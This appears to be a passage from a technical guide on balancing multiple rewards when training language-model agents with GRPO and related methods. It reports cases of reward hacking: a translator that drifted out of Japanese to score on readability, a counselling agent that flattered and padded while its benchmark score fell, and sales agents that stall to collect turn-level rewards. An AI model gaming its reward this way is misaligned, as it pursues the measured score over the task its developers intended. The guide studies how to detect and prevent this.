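The developer then does three short training runs from the same starting policy, with a sale worth 5 points in the first, 10 in the second and 20 in the third. The developer compares the agents' behavior, such as how often they repeat the pitch, ask about the owner's needs or ask for the sale. If repetition increases with the sale reward, that reward is probably causing it.

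If behaviour doesn't change, either reward could be dominating completely, at least with GRPO. In a group without a sale, the sale reward is 0 whatever its weight. In a group where the sale reward already dominates, normalisation cancels most of the change. For the eight calls, the influence of the turn-level rewards is −0.51, −0.62 and −0.67 at the three settings. The share of groups without a sale helps to show which reward dominates.

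Removing a reward gives a clearer contrast than lowering its coefficient. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, agents trained with a small prediction reward almost never succeeded, even when its coefficient was lowered tenfold, but agents trained without it succeeded about half the time.

Short runs can also end before the failure starts. The agents in that paper were still doing well at step 25 but had collapsed by step 85. Short runs are therefore better for seeing which behaviours a reward encourages than for predicting the outcome of training.

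### During training: plot each reward separately

*G3PO* shows why separate curves matter. In one experiment, GRPO trained a model on the sum of two rewards, one for a correct answer and one from a model that scored the reasoning. When training ran three times as long, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%, while the reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and the average answer grew from 410 to 981 tokens. The small drop in accuracy alone could have been mistaken for noise, but the three changes together suggest that the model was learning to write longer answers that scored well on reasoning without being correct more often. In *GDPO*, the correctness score also began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO on summed rewards.

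Verma saw a larger drop in an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward had five components: the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, its support in the retrieved text, and penalties for cost, redundant searches and malformed commands. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 the figure had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward was about 0.50 and the score for support in the text was about 88%. When training later collapsed, Verma suspected the limit on reply length and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

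A few other curves help to explain a change in the rewards. Each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward's average | One reward rising while another falls | A reward that is a poor measure of quality |
| Each reward's spread within groups | A reward that no longer affects the update | Whether the remaining spread reflects skill or luck |
| Entropy | Wording that narrows to a few fixed phrases | The same pitch to every owner in varied words |
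| Reply length | Padding | Short replies with no content |
| Repeated phrases, within and across calls | A pitch or opening used again and again | The same demand rephrased at every turn |
| Session length | Stalling to collect turn-level rewards | Wasted turns in calls of normal length |

Both comparisons are needed to detect repetition. Comparing replies across conversations would have exposed the negotiator that used only five different replies in a whole test. Counting matching words can miss a demand that an agent repeats in different wording.

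Interpreting a reward's spread also requires its average, because a reward can stop varying when the agent succeeds or when it fails. If the repetition penalty stops varying because no call contains a repeat, the agent has learned what the penalty was meant to teach, but if the sale reward stops varying because nobody buys, the agent has nothing to learn from it.

Verma also logs transcripts to find out why an agent fails. On one set of questions, the search agent usually found the right evidence but extracted the wrong phrase from it. On another, about obscure subjects, it often failed to find the evidence. A reward curve would show both as wrong answers. For the café agent, the log could record whether the owner hung up, objected to the fees or was still talking when the call reached its turn limit.

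As rules of thumb, Verma treats entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps, or a KL divergence from the reference model above about 0.5, as a warning sign. Comparing entropy with its value at the start of the run is better than using a fixed threshold, since one of Verma's own search agents started at only 0.188. Low entropy can also accompany real improvement, so Verma advises stopping a run when entropy is low, the rewards in each group hardly vary, and held-out results have stopped improving. Any one of these signs alone is a reason to look more closely.

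A flat reward curve doesn't prove that training has failed. In Verma's runs, the reward lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, though this lag may differ in other projects. The agent may still be learning if rewards vary within groups, but waiting is unlikely to help if rewards are identical within most groups.

### Test whether replies still depend on the conversation

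Entropy can't detect template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning stays varied but stops depending on its input. Wang and colleagues, in *RAGEN-2*, built a check for this from the sessions that training already produces. They take $G$ pieces of reasoning for each of $P$ inputs and ask the policy how probable each piece would be after every input in the batch. The retrieval accuracy is the share of pieces for which the true input gives the highest probability:

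$$\text{retrieval accuracy} = \frac{\#\{(i,k) : p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_i) > p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j) \text{ for every } j \neq i\}}{P\,G}$$

Here $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th piece of reasoning written for input $X_i$, and # is the number of pieces that meet the condition. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the input at all, accuracy falls to chance, $1/P$, which is 12.5% with eight inputs and 1.6% with 64. The check needs no second model, but the policy has to score every piece of reasoning against every input.

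In their training runs, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the output format didn't help, because runs with almost perfectly valid output could still have reasoning that ignored the input. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments where they tracked it. Length is easier to log, but shorter reasoning might just mean that a model has become more efficient.

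Measures of this kind don't always track performance. In one Sokoban experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the best and worst attempts in each group. The success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while a related measure of how much the reasoning depended on the input fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A drop is therefore a good reason to read transcripts but isn't enough to justify stopping a run.

On sales calls, the check makes sense only for later replies, once the owners have said different things, such as one complaining about fees and another mentioning a contract with a bank. The agent can't see the description of the owner, so its opening lines should be much the same for everyone. The developer should also remove names and other copied details, because a canned pitch that contains the owner's name would be easy to match to the right call.

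Wang and colleagues also offer a quick test of whether discarding low-variance groups is likely to help. From a single batch, they compute each group's reward variance, then divide the standard deviation of these variances by their mean. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where discarding helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it hurt. Three settings are too few to set a threshold. In the café example, a high ratio could simply mean that some groups contain a sale and others don't.

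### Compare the gradients from the two rewards

The gradient shows how each reward would change the policy. With GRPO, a call's advantage splits into a part from the sale reward $S$ and a part from the turn-level total $T$:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{S-\bar{S}}{\sigma} + \frac{T-\bar{T}}{\sigma}$$

Both parts use the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the summed reward. The developer computes one gradient from each part, $g_S$ and $g_T$. On the first update from a batch, before clipping has any effect, the two add up to the whole reward gradient. Their lengths show which reward pushes harder, and their cosine similarity shows whether they push the same way:

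$$\cos(g_S, g_T) = \frac{\langle g_S, g_T\rangle}{\|g_S\|\,\|g_T\|}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular directions, and −1 means opposite directions.

A large model's gradients are spread over many processors, but they can be compared without being assembled in one place. In *GAC* (2026), each processor computes three dot products on its own portion, and a single exchange adds up the results. The paper uses this to compare successive updates, but the same arithmetic works for the gradients of two rewards. The main overhead is computing and storing a second gradient.

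For basic GRPO, this comparison may add little to the influence calculation. If the gradients of the eight calls were equally long and mutually perpendicular, the cosine would equal the correlation between the two rewards, −0.71, and the sale gradient would be 7.1 times as long as the other. The comparison is more useful when each reply has its own advantage, as in PPO, because a single score per call no longer describes the update.

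A large gradient isn't necessarily useful. Wang and colleagues found substantial gradients from the task reward even for prompts whose rewards hardly varied and so carried almost no useful signal. One way to check for noise is to compute the sale gradient separately on two halves of a batch, with different owners in each. If the two gradients repeatedly point in unrelated directions, most of the sale gradient's magnitude is noise.

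Sudden jumps in gradient length are also hard to interpret. In *G3PO*, GRPO's gradient exceeded twice its median length on 7% of steps and peaked at almost five times the median. *EP-GRPO* (2026) also reports spikes but treats them as a good sign. Its method adds a second learning signal that still works when every answer in a group gets the same outcome reward, and it earned higher average rewards than GRPO. However, a café agent would also keep a sizeable gradient if turn-level rewards determined the updates in every group without a sale. Measuring each reward's gradient separately would show which one caused a jump, and sales in held-out conversations could then be used to check whether the jump helped.

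### Use a different judge and read the best transcripts

None of these checks shows whether a reward measures the right thing. For example, when Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling agent in their multi-turn experiment, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash as the patient, the reward-model score kept rising after the score on the MindEval benchmark had begun to fall. The agent had only one reward, so plotting the components separately would have shown a single rising curve and no sign of a problem.

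Baldo and colleagues also ran the experiment with a second language model that looked for bad habits and wrote penalties for them. By step 195, it had identified 13:

- Three were ways of overloading the patient: several questions in one reply, menus of suggestions, and questions that offered ready-made answers.
- Four added padding, by elaborating on the patient's own plan, recapping what the patient had said, hedging simple questions, or offering reassurance before changing the subject.
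- Two involved undeserved praise, for example calling an ordinary remark "powerful".
- Three made the agent sound scripted: numbered plans, comments on where the conversation was going, and a routine closing question such as whether there was anything else to discuss.
- The last was a reply that didn't follow from what the patient had just said.

A human reader could find such habits in much the same way. In the main, single-reply experiment, the monitoring model examined 32 replies every five training steps, two from each of 16 groups. Each reply was labeled as having a positive or negative advantage. The model looked for flaws in the higher-scoring replies and could propose a penalty only if the flaw appeared in at least two groups. Comparing replies to the same patient helps separate what the reward encourages from what the situation calls for.

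This comparison misses any habit that appears in every reply, because such a habit no longer distinguishes high scores from low ones. The reader should therefore also compare the best transcripts with the sample taken before training. Baldo and colleagues note that their method can find a habit only after it has appeared in the agent's output.

The list of habits is also an imperfect measure of harm. After single-reply training without penalties, more than 90% of the agent's replies showed at least one habit from that experiment's list, but a language model wrote the list, and some items, such as asking two questions at once, are ordinary in conversation. The benchmark gives stronger evidence of harm. Its rating for natural communication, on a scale of 1 to 6, fell from 3.29 at the agent's best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training.

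GLM 5.2 both judged the benchmark and wrote the penalties, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. The agent trained without penalties declined in all three models' ratings.

| Judge | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 |

Because the judges agree, a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result. Scores can't be compared across judges, since the three judges' scores for the same checkpoint differ by up to 0.21. New judges also can't reveal a fault in the simulated patient, because they read the same conversations. Finding such a fault requires a second simulator or, better, some conversations with people.

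### Symptoms and confirming tests

The table applies these checks to the café agent. The middle column gives a first guess, because most of the symptoms have several possible causes.

| Symptom | Likely dominant reward | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level rewards rise while sales stay flat or fall | Turn-level | Count the groups in which all calls have the same outcome, and compute the inversion rate in the rest |
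| More and more calls reach the turn limit | Turn-level | Compare the total reward for stalling with that for an honest attempt that fails |
| Sales rise, but replies become repetitive, pushy or unreadable | Session-level | Halve the sale reward and see whether the habit weakens |
| Sales rise only with the training simulator | Session-level | Test the same agent with another simulator or with people |
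| Both rewards rise, but an independent judge's score falls | Possibly turn-level, but the reward itself may be faulty | Train briefly on the turn-level reward alone and rescore with the independent judge |
| Replies vary in wording but ignore what the owner said | Unclear | Measure retrieval accuracy on later replies and the reward spread within groups |
| Halving or doubling the sale reward changes nothing | Either, if its dominance is complete | Check how many groups contain both sales and refusals, then remove one reward |

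The test for stalling requires no training. It would have exposed the problem in the software agent that kept searching until it ran out of turns.

### False alarms

The company may want the sale reward's influence to be close to 1. In that case, the developer needs to check whether the replies are still acceptable, for instance whether owners complain or hang up more often. Turn-level rewards can also regain influence late in training because almost every call ends in a sale, which is not a problem if sales stay high.

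Scores can change even when the agent hasn't. For example, a developer that rents its judge or simulator may get a new version without noticing. The developer can test the judge by rescoring a fixed set of old transcripts, which should get about the same scores as before. It can test the simulator by rerunning the starting policy and comparing its sale rate and call length with the original sample. Verma describes a related fault, in which training and evaluation format the conversation differently. A typical sign is a high rate of badly formatted replies in evaluation but none in training.

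Differences between single runs are easy to overinterpret, because the same setup gives different results with different random seeds. Verma estimates how many runs each setup needs before a real difference $\Delta$ becomes reliably detectable:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, and the two constants correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $\sigma$ at 5 percentage points, as in Verma's runs, each setup needs about 16 runs to detect a difference of 5 points and 99 to detect one of 2 points. Three runs per setup can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The runs that halve and double the sale reward can therefore reveal large changes in behaviour, such as a habit spreading to most replies, but not small changes in the sale rate.

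The number of test conversations also matters. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 conversations and 4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from one dataset but 55.6% on 500. Results can differ even between large tests. Two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave another checkpoint averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. That gap is larger than the search agent's fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, so a decline is convincing only if the same questions, settings and scoring code produced both figures.

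## Scaling each reward separately

A developer who finds that one reward dominates can normalise each reward separately, putting them on a common scale before adding them. GRPO instead adds the rewards first and then normalises the total. Ichihara and colleagues used separate normalisation in the algorithm MO-GRPO, and researchers at NVIDIA used it in GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization). Yang and colleagues developed their own version, HIAN, for sales agents.

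### Normalise first, then add

MO-GRPO normalises each reward over the group as if it were the only one, then adds up the normalised scores of each call $g$:

$$\hat{A}_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(g) - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

GDPO does the same and then normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that the advantages don't grow when a designer adds more rewards. Some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge without this last step.

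*GDPO* illustrates the method with two answers to one question and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The table gives the advantages of the two answers without the batch step.

| Total scores | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

The values are 0.71 rather than 1 because the paper divides by $n-1$ to compute the standard deviation. With GDPO, an answer that scores higher on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that scores higher on a single reward.

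A second example in the paper contains an error. Three answers each total 1 point, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. *GDPO* claims that normalising the rewards separately gives these answers non-zero advantages. But each answer earns only one of the two rewards, so its two normalised scores are opposites and add up to zero. The method can distinguish these answers only if the rewards have unequal weights.

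### The eight calls again

The table below applies separate normalisation to the eight calls to one café owner, in which calls 4 and 6 ended in a sale.

| Call | Turn-level total, normalised | Sale, normalised | New advantage | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 | −0.58 | +0.24 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| 3 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −1.39 | −0.77 |
| 4 (sale) | −1.63 | +1.73 | +0.10 | +1.66 |
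| 5 | +1.63 | −0.58 | +1.06 | −0.38 |
| 6 (sale) | −0.82 | +1.73 | +0.92 | +1.79 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| 8 | +0.82 | −0.58 | +0.24 | −0.51 |

Ichihara and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the influence of each reward. Every normalised reward has variance 1, so its covariance with the sum is 1 plus its correlations with the other rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum gives

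$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, \hat{A}) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{K + Y}}$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s correlations with the other rewards, and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_i$. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, this simplifies to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ for both. In the eight calls $\rho$ is −0.71, so both influences are 0.38. Under GRPO they were 0.99 for the sale and −0.62 for the turn-level rewards.

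The update now favours good replies, but a sale influences it much less. Call 5 has the highest advantage, even though the owner refused. Call 4 ended in a sale, but its advantage is almost zero.

By the same formula, two unrelated rewards each have an influence of 0.71, and two exactly opposed rewards cancel. With three or more rewards, the influences are equal only if each reward is equally correlated with the rest. If a company normalises five unrelated style checks separately and adds them to the sale reward, the sale's influence falls to $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, so it accounts for only a sixth of the variation in the advantage. The company can avoid this by adding the style checks into one turn-level score before normalising.

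### What a sale is now worth

The main objection to giving the rewards equal influence is that it discards the designer's priorities. A sale raises a call's normalised score by $10/4.330 = 2.31$, and one point of reply quality raises it by $1/0.6124 = 1.63$. A sale is therefore worth 1.41 points of reply quality, although the company valued it at 10. Raising the sale reward to 100 would not change this ratio, because the reward's standard deviation would also grow tenfold.

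Ichihara and colleagues prove that changing a reward's units can't change how MO-GRPO ranks the outputs in a group. They count this as an advantage because a designer can combine off-the-shelf rewards without tuning their scales. Ignoring units is useful when they are arbitrary, as with a neural network's score, but harmful when the company chose the numbers deliberately.

The exchange rate between sales and reply quality also changes during training. If a share $p$ of a group's calls end in a sale and the turn-level totals have standard deviation $\sigma_T$, a sale is worth $\sigma_T/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ points of reply quality. Suppose the agent learns to write more uniform replies and $\sigma_T$ halves. The value of a sale in the same group then halves to 0.71 points. As $\sigma_T$ shrinks further, smaller and smaller flaws in style are enough to offset a sale.

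A designer can restore priorities by weighting each normalised reward before adding them up, as *GDPO* proposes. The next table gives the share of the variation in advantages that comes from turn-level rewards, for groups of eight calls and under the same assumptions as the earlier table of sale rates.

| Sale rate | GRPO | Separate, equal weights | Separate, turn-level weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
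| 2% | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| 5% | 67% | 75% | 21% |
| 20% | 19% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 45% | 64% | 14% |

With equal weights, separate normalisation doesn't help an agent that rarely sells, because in a group without a sale the sale reward still contributes nothing and the turn-level rewards still get their full normalised size. Weights help because they apply after the division, so the division can't cancel them. A turn-level weight of 0.3 keeps the turn-level share between 8% and 38%, whereas under GRPO it ranges from 3% to 86%. However, if no call in the batch ends in a sale, GDPO's batch step scales the turn-level rewards back up to full size.

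### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. The table gives results for two of their three models.

| Model and training | Judge prefers trained model | Readability | Accuracy |
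|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama, GRPO | 35.6% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama, Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina, untrained | – | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 66.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Sarashina, Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 76.8% | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and GRPO raised it by teaching Llama to avoid difficult Japanese words. Eventually the model stopped using Japanese. One of its translations was an English sentence about technology, which scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 for accuracy. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly and didn't produce this behaviour.

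Ichihara and colleagues saw the same thing happen in Chinese. The share of Llama's output that was not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

When the readability reward included a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese output dropped to 1.2%. The judge preferred GRPO's translations to those of the untrained model 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. MO-GRPO scored 74.0% with the same reward. The penalty closed most of the gap between the two methods, so a designer who can identify the loophole may gain more by closing it than by rescaling the rewards. Separate normalisation is more useful against loopholes that nobody has noticed.

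Another test suggests that recomputing the scale for every group isn't essential. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. This also prevented the hacking and worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. For the café agent, fixed constants would also keep the trade-off between sales and replies stable. But calculating them requires a sample in advance, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that the statistics differ between text domains, which can make learning unstable.

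When two rewards conflict, MO-GRPO may hardly train the model. In a test on following general instructions, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed Llama's scores, which went from 5.26 and 0.42 before training to 5.28 and 0.42 after. GRPO raised the first score to 5.56 and lowered the second to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues consider leaving the model nearly unchanged the best response to such a conflict, but a company willing to accept slightly longer answers in exchange for better ones would disagree.

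### GDPO on tools and mathematics

In NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment, small Qwen models had to call the right software function with the right arguments. The reward for correctness ran from −3 to 3, and the reward for format was 0 or 1. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of its output was correctly formatted with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO doesn't change the balance between two rewards in a group. With that version of GRPO, the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its output was correctly formatted.

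The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a hard competition, with the share of overlong answers in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

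GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but it didn't bring accuracy above the untrained level. Models learn to keep answers short much more easily than they learn to solve problems. In the training curves for the smallest model, both methods reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO.

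Changing the weights gave the designers little control here. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the 7-billion-parameter model's share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. This may be partly because violations are rare. If one of 16 answers is too long, separate normalisation gives it a length score of about −3.9. Even at half weight, this outweighs the score of about +1 that a correct answer gets in a group where half are correct. But the weights had just as little effect under GRPO, so this can't be the whole explanation.

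### Which replies to compare

In a dialogue, the designer also has to decide which scores to normalise together. One option is to normalise each call's turn-level total, but if each clean reply earns 1 point, these totals may vary mostly because some calls last longer. Normalising them separately from the sale reward would then give call length the same influence as the sale and encourage the agent to stall. Averaging over the replies in a call avoids this problem but gives every reply the same credit.

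*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores individual replies in emotional-support conversations. A judge model tracks what a distressed user still needs along three dimensions: understanding of the situation, emotional warmth and practical encouragement. The user's state is a point in three-dimensional space, where the origin means all needs are met. The immediate reward for a reply, $r_{i,t}$, is the reduction in distance to the origin, so a reply that reduces the distance from 10 to 8 earns 2. MICA also computes the return, $G_{i,t}$, because a reply can help several turns later.

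MICA normalises these two quantities over different sets of replies:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}_t(G)}{\mathrm{std}_t(G)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The method compares each return with the returns of other sessions at the same turn number $t$, but compares each immediate reward with those of all replies in the group, whatever their turn. Zhang and colleagues chose this split because returns in their runs rose steadily with the turn number, while immediate rewards showed no trend. Pooling the returns would have favored late replies merely for being late. In the café example, the bias would favor early replies instead. With twelve clean replies worth 1 point each, the return falls from 12 at the first reply to 1 at the last, so a pooled comparison would rate the greeting above average and the closing reply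 below average.

Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with GRPO and with a version of REINFORCE++ that normalises only the immediate rewards, across the whole batch. The scores are averages over three seeds on EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
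| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO used the same rewards but gave every reply in a session the same advantage, so part of MICA's lead comes from scoring replies individually. The gap of 4.6 to 7.9 points between the last two columns more closely measures what the returns and the choice of comparison groups add. Zhang and colleagues also tried each half of the formula alone on two of the models. Comparing returns by turn number gave stable training but lower final rewards, and comparing immediate rewards over the group gave less stable gradients.

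These results support choosing each score's comparison group according to how that score behaves. MICA derives both quantities from the same distance, so the results don't test two rewards that a designer chose separately. Comparing returns by turn number also leaves few to compare late in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues sampled four sessions per prompt, and if only two of them reach turn 14, normalisation turns their returns into +1 and −1, however small the difference between them.

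### When failed sessions run longer

Pooling over turns can also give longer sessions more weight when session-level rewards are normalised. Some programs copy a session's final reward to each of its turns and then take the mean and standard deviation over all turns in the group, so a session with twelve turns counts twelve times. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Compared with normalising over sessions, pooling multiplies the advantage of a success by $\sqrt{\Delta}$ and the negative advantage of a failure by $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the average number of turns in failed sessions divided by the average in successful ones.

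In the paper's training run, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved mathematics problems with a code tool. Over the last 300 of 500 steps, failed sessions averaged 3.03 turns and successful ones 2.16, so the ratio $\Delta$ was about 1.40 and $\sqrt{\Delta}$ about 1.18. Pooling therefore made successes count about 18% more and failures about 16% less. In a café where refused calls last twice as long as sales, the factors would be 1.41 for sales and 0.71 for refusals.

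Whether this is an error depends on how the program averages the update. Pooling gives successes more weight than failures if every session counts equally. If every turn counts equally, long failures would otherwise have more weight, and pooling balances the positive and negative advantages.

Even then, the balance holds only for turns as a whole. Failed sessions in the training run contained more tool-call text per turn, partly because the model retried after errors. As a result, tool calls, including those that had worked, received negative credit overall in 80.8% of batches. Over the same run, accuracy rose to 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500. A sales agent could similarly unlearn a good answer to objections if objections come up mostly in long calls that end in a refusal.

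### A nearly constant reward

Separate normalisation can also turn a trivial difference into a large advantage. Suppose seven of eight calls have a turn-level total of 7 and the eighth has 6.9, because one reply ran slightly long. The standard deviation is 0.033, so the eighth call gets a normalised score of −2.65. If that call was one of two sales in the group, its sale adds 1.73, leaving an advantage of −0.91, and the update would discourage a successful call. Under GRPO, the variation in the sale reward would have made this difference negligible. The noise bound from *RAGEN-2* applies to each reward separately here, so a noisy judge can do harm even when the sale reward varies widely.

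Programs usually add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that reasons about images, relies on $\epsilon$ to stabilise a reward that hardly varies within a group. This works if every reward in the group is identical, since zero divided by $\epsilon$ is zero. But if the standard deviation is 0.033, an $\epsilon$ of, say, one millionth barely changes the scores. With $\epsilon$ at half a point, the eighth call's score would shrink from −2.65 to −0.16. A developer who wants $\epsilon$ to dampen small variations has to choose it in the reward's own units, as the smallest difference worth learning from.

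### Four failed runs on a search agent

Verma tried normalising each of the Wikipedia search agent's five reward components separately and couldn't make it work. Verma also calls this method GDPO, short for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, but distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO. The table lists the four attempts.

| Run | What Verma normalised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five components | Failed |
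| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| G3 | The same, counted only under a condition | Ran out of memory near step 213, having learned nothing |
| G4 | Components weighted by their marginal usefulness, within a budget | Learned nothing by about step 250 |

None of the runs with separately normalised rewards matched an earlier run that added the components into one reward and made the secondary ones depend on a correct answer. Verma attributes this to correlation between the components. An agent that searches well also supports its answers better and incurs higher costs. Verma's explanation is that the separately normalised signals therefore conflict and partly cancel.

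Theorem 2 supports only part of this. Positively correlated rewards reinforce each other after normalisation, so answer quality and support in the retrieved text shouldn't cancel. A cost penalty could well cancel both, since good searches cost more. Dilution, which Verma also mentions, is a simpler explanation. With five uncorrelated components of equal weight, answer quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the advantage.

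The runs are weak evidence against the method in general, because Verma didn't measure the best scores of G1 and G2, and a hardware limit ended G3. Others have chosen NVIDIA's version for similar work. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a search agent on a weighted sum of normalised rewards. In Verma's failed runs, the number of turns per session became erratic and spiked about fifteen steps before the reward fell. Verma now treats 1.5 times the usual number as a warning sign, but notes that the threshold may not suit other projects.

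### Keeping the raw sum

Two later methods respond to these objections by changing what the algorithm divides by. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, normalise each reward separately but then weight it by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in the group, multiplied by the designer's weight $w_k$:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k \hat{A}_k}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \left(R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R_k)\right)}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

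The second form follows because multiplying by $\sigma_k$ cancels the division in $\hat{A}_k$, leaving the weighted sum of rewards minus its mean in the numerator. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the sum, while DVAO divides it by the sum of the standard deviations, which is at least as large.

For the eight calls, the denominator grows from 3.92 to 4.94, so every advantage shrinks by 21%. The influences stay at 0.99 and −0.62. DVAO keeps the designer's 10-to-1 trade-off between the rewards within a group and doesn't magnify a nearly constant reward, but the sale still dominates. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward with more variation carries a stronger signal and deserves more weight, which is the opposite of MO-GRPO's aim.

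The experiments compare several methods with equal weights. The table shows average results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calls.

| Training | Maths: correct | Maths: within length limit | Tools: correct | Tools: right format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 36.1% | 5.7% |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 39.0% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
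| Separate normalisation | 38.8% | 96.2% | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 52.7% | 65.9% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 56.7% | 76.7% |

GDPO's mathematics result is far below that of the untrained model, even though almost all its answers met the length limit. An 8-billion-parameter model did equally badly, with 14.7% correct. This contradicts NVIDIA's results on a similar task, although NVIDIA started from models that already had training in reasoning or instructions. The method in the row above GDPO normalises the rewards separately but omits the batch step, and its result did not collapse, so the batch step may be the cause. If most groups have no variation in either reward, the batch's standard deviation is small, and dividing by it inflates the remaining differences. Jiang and colleagues report a single checkpoint for each method, so chance may also have contributed.

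*CorrGRPO*, by Hu and colleagues, also keeps the sum of the rewards minus its mean. It divides this by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. For the eight calls, the denominator is $\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.71} = 0.77$. The balance within each group is again the same as under GRPO, but the balance between groups improves. Under GRPO, a point of reply quality added 0.26 to the advantage in the group with two sales and 1.63 in the group without a sale. Under CorrGRPO, it adds 1.31 and 1.00 respectively, so a polite refusal in the group without a sale no longer counts six times as much as equal politeness in the other group.

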